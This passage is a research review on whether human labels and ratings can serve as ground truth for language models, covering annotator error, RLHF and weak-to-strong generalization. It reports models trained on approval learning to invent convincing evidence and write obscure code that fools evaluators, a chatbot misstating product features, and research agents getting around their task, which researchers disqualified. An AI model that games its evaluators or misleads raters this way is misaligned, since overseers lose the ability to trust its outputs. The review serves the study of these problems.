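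These results are correlations, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They suggest extending the work to debate, where models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Shared errors could weaken debate too, because neither model would point out a mistake they both make.

The same study suggests that some divergence between people and models could be useful. When the researchers trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more if the two had initially made different mistakes. A person may likewise catch errors that another model would share, even if the person is less accurate overall. But people can still make the results worse by overruling a model. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, when participants did so, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers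 they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time.

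## When can human judgments serve as ground truth?

Human judgments can serve as ground truth when the question is what people expect, do or want. When a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, human judgments are only evidence about that answer, and a model that disagrees with them may be right.

In the earlier example of Elvis Presley's birthplace, whether human judgments can serve as ground truth depends on the aim. If the aim is to model readers, someone who slows down at "Tupelo" has made no mistake, and a model that gives the word a high probability is wrong about that reader. If the aim is to say where Presley was born, the answer is Tupelo even if nine people in ten say Memphis. If the aim is to help someone who asks about Presley, that person decides whether one line or a full biography is better, though they may choose differently if they read both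 answers instead of glancing at them.

| Aim | Role of human judgments | A model that departs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Model how people read | the target | is wrong, even if it predicts the text better |
| Give correct answers | fallible evidence | may be right |
| Serve people's preferences | part of the standard, if people have thought about it | is wrong if people would still object on reflection |

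Data about readers have flaws too. Reading times include delays unrelated to expectation, and cloze tasks collect too few responses to estimate the probabilities of unlikely words. But researchers correct these flaws to learn what readers expect, not which word comes next in the text.

### Labels as evidence about a correct answer

Developers often pay people, known as annotators, to label examples, then score a model by how often it matches the labels. Suppose annotators answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are right 90 per cent of the time. A model is right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. With only two possible answers, the model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

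0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A second model has learned to copy the annotators, including their mistakes.

| | Matches the labels | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 86% | 95% |
| Copying model | 100% | 90% |

The labels put the copying model 14 points ahead, although it is 5 points less accurate.

An expert can correct the ranking by judging only the 140 questions on which the independent model and the labels differ. The model is right on 95 of these and the annotators on 45. The two models give the same answer on the other 860 questions, so those can't affect which model ranks higher. After the expert corrects the 95 wrong labels, the independent model matches 95.5 per cent of the labels and the copying model 90.5 per cent. Both scores are half a point too high because the annotators and both models made the same mistake on five questions that the expert didn't check.

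The repair fails if the expert shares too many of the annotators' misconceptions. If the expert makes the same mistake as the annotators on 50 of the 95 questions, the expert sides with the labels 95 times and against them 45 times.

Human judgments can sometimes serve as ground truth if people have enough time. QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, takes its correct answers from three to five readers with no time limit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave other experienced readers three minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a QuALITY question was correct. These readers were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

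Other answers can be checked without relying on opinion, for example by running a program on test cases. APPS, a set of programming problems, averages 34 tests per problem, while the programmers in a pilot for the same study wrote only 2.4 simple ones per program. Reference answers can also be wrong, as some in *Humanity's Last Exam* were, so a mismatch between a strong model's answer and the answer key is a reason to check both.

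A model trained on flawed labels can help find the flaws. *RLTHF* (2025) used two datasets in which people had compared pairs of responses. The researchers trained a model to predict people's choices, then reversed the 20 to 25 per cent of labels that did not match its predictions. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, though some of the reversed labels may have been right.

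### When annotators disagree

Many questions about language have more than one reasonable answer. In natural language inference, for example, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. If they are asked whether "A woman is holding a guitar on a stage" implies "A woman is performing", someone who imagines a concert may say yes, while someone who imagines a technician setting up may not.

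Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied such disagreements in five popular inference datasets. They asked people to rate on a scale how strongly one sentence supported another, instead of choosing a category. Reported agreement on the datasets was high, but people persistently disagreed about particular examples. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of their data. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as lapses of attention, and argues that developers lose information when they keep only the majority's label.

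One alternative is to compare a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people say the guitar sentence implies a performance and 40 per cent say it doesn't. One model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both favour the majority's answer, so both are scored as correct. But the average surprisal of a randomly chosen person's answer is 0.97 bits under the first model and 2.67 under the second, because the second model is far too confident. As with cloze, a handful of responses gives only a rough estimate of the true spread.

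*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that ambiguity in the sentences is a central source of disagreement, and that researchers should try to detect it. But disagreement can also come from error. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), annotators disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario, and typically only one label was correct. A split vote is therefore a reason to examine the example, but it doesn't prove that both answers are acceptable. Plank regards separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

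### Does a rating express a preference?

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method assumes that people have preferences about the responses and that their judgments express those preferences.

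*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that both assumptions often fail. Annotators with no opinion may still give a rating because the task requires one. Others form a view on the spot, and it may change with the wording of the question or the order of the responses. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive.

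To detect the first two problems, researchers can repeat a question later, reword it or reverse the order of the responses. Some inconsistency is legitimate, since a person who chooses response A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it. These tests also don't detect consistent misinterpretations, such as an annotator always reading "helpful" as "informative".

In an analysis of two datasets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who picks numbers at random pulls every average towards 50, so careless answers don't cancel out. The result shows how much the labels depend on which annotators are included, but not that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ordinary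 comparisons, especially between clearly good and bad responses, reflect stable preferences.

### Confident style and factual errors

Even careful raters may reward the wrong qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of people rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

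The paid annotators who marked errors were unreliable too. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The annotators missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. When models wrote cautiously, the annotators marked more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer.

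Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but this could be because better responses sound more confident, not because raters reward confidence. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of bias, although the researchers knew what they were looking for and call their checks an estimate, not an unbiased standard.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

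A customer can be pleased with shopping advice until the product arrives. To study this, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked 200 people to use a chatbot to choose a product in an imaginary shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

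The researchers trained one version of a model on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, then compared the two.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same ratings at first, although one led far more people to decisions they regretted. In one example, that chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. People's judgment was a good standard here once they had the relevant facts. The ratings used for training came from another language model playing the customer, so the study is only indirect evidence about what a chatbot would learn from human ratings.

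*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top rating rose sharply to more than 80 per cent, but misleading language also became more common. On political topics, for example, the model used more vague, evasive wording and more empty rhetoric.

### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained one model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to solve APPS programming problems. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. To imitate how human evaluators check programs, they rewarded the APPS model when its program passed a problem's two simplest tests.

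Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, but people approved more of the outputs. The table also gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

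The model trained on QuALITY learned to invent more convincing evidence, and the one trained on APPS learned to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent at least as much time as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

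Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The QuALITY model had received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models had not received the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. Some programming problems were also cut short.

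When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that could reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They then cut the stories short again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

They reran only the QuALITY setting with the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They report that the original team defended the missing text as realistic, since human evaluators also lack time to read everything. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that a model trained with an uninformed judge can fool people, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

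### Training a strong model on weak labels

If models become better than people at a task, human labels will contain mistakes that the models could have avoided. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem by using a small model in place of human annotators. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a large model on these labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do.

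Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large one is right 90 per cent of the time after training on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75 per cent when trained on the small model's labels instead, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that perfectly copied the small one would score 0.

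On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. Larger models also copied fewer of the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already knows much of what the task requires, so even flawed labels can bring out that knowledge. With the weakest labels and the largest model, the median share of the gap recovered (PGR) was only about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when training also rewarded the model for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the labels.

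The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. The PGR there was usually about 0.1. When the gap between the models was large, the large model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the small model's mistakes.

Small models are also an imperfect substitute for human annotators. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about human behaviour, including typical mistakes, so they may imitate their annotators more easily than the large models in these experiments imitated the small ones. The large models' training text also included human answers to similar tasks. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out, because there are no human answers that demonstrate it.

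### Weak-to-strong results since 2023

Later work confirmed that label quality matters. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between the weak and strong models widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the strong model's errors, which depend on the weak model's accuracy and calibration. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

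AI agents achieved the highest reported PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the PGR for predicting preferences between chat responses. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

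However, a version of the agents' work produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. Some agents also found ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model's labels. The researchers caught and disqualified such solutions. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against correct answers, but developers would have no such server for a task whose answers nobody knows.

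Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without outside labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other:

score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

Here α sets how much predictability counts. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct.

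In one test, five annotators and a model judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and the bloggers' own statements served as the correct answers. The annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. The model reached 80 per cent with either its own labels or the correct ones, but did worse when given the annotators' labels. Human judgments were therefore a poor standard for this task, which the researchers could tell only because they had the bloggers' statements.

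The same method failed when the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun. The model did no better than chance at choosing those poems, because it couldn't infer this preference from what it had learned about good poetry. A model may be able to tell whether a sum is correct without human labels, but it can't learn an unusual personal preference without some evidence from the person.

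For some work, people can neither check the answer nor judge it reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives open-ended research as an example and considers two remedies. Developers could train models on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, or split the work into parts that people can judge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train on easier tasks or without labels. All of them did worse when the data contained a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. Developers might not notice such failures without correct answers for comparison.
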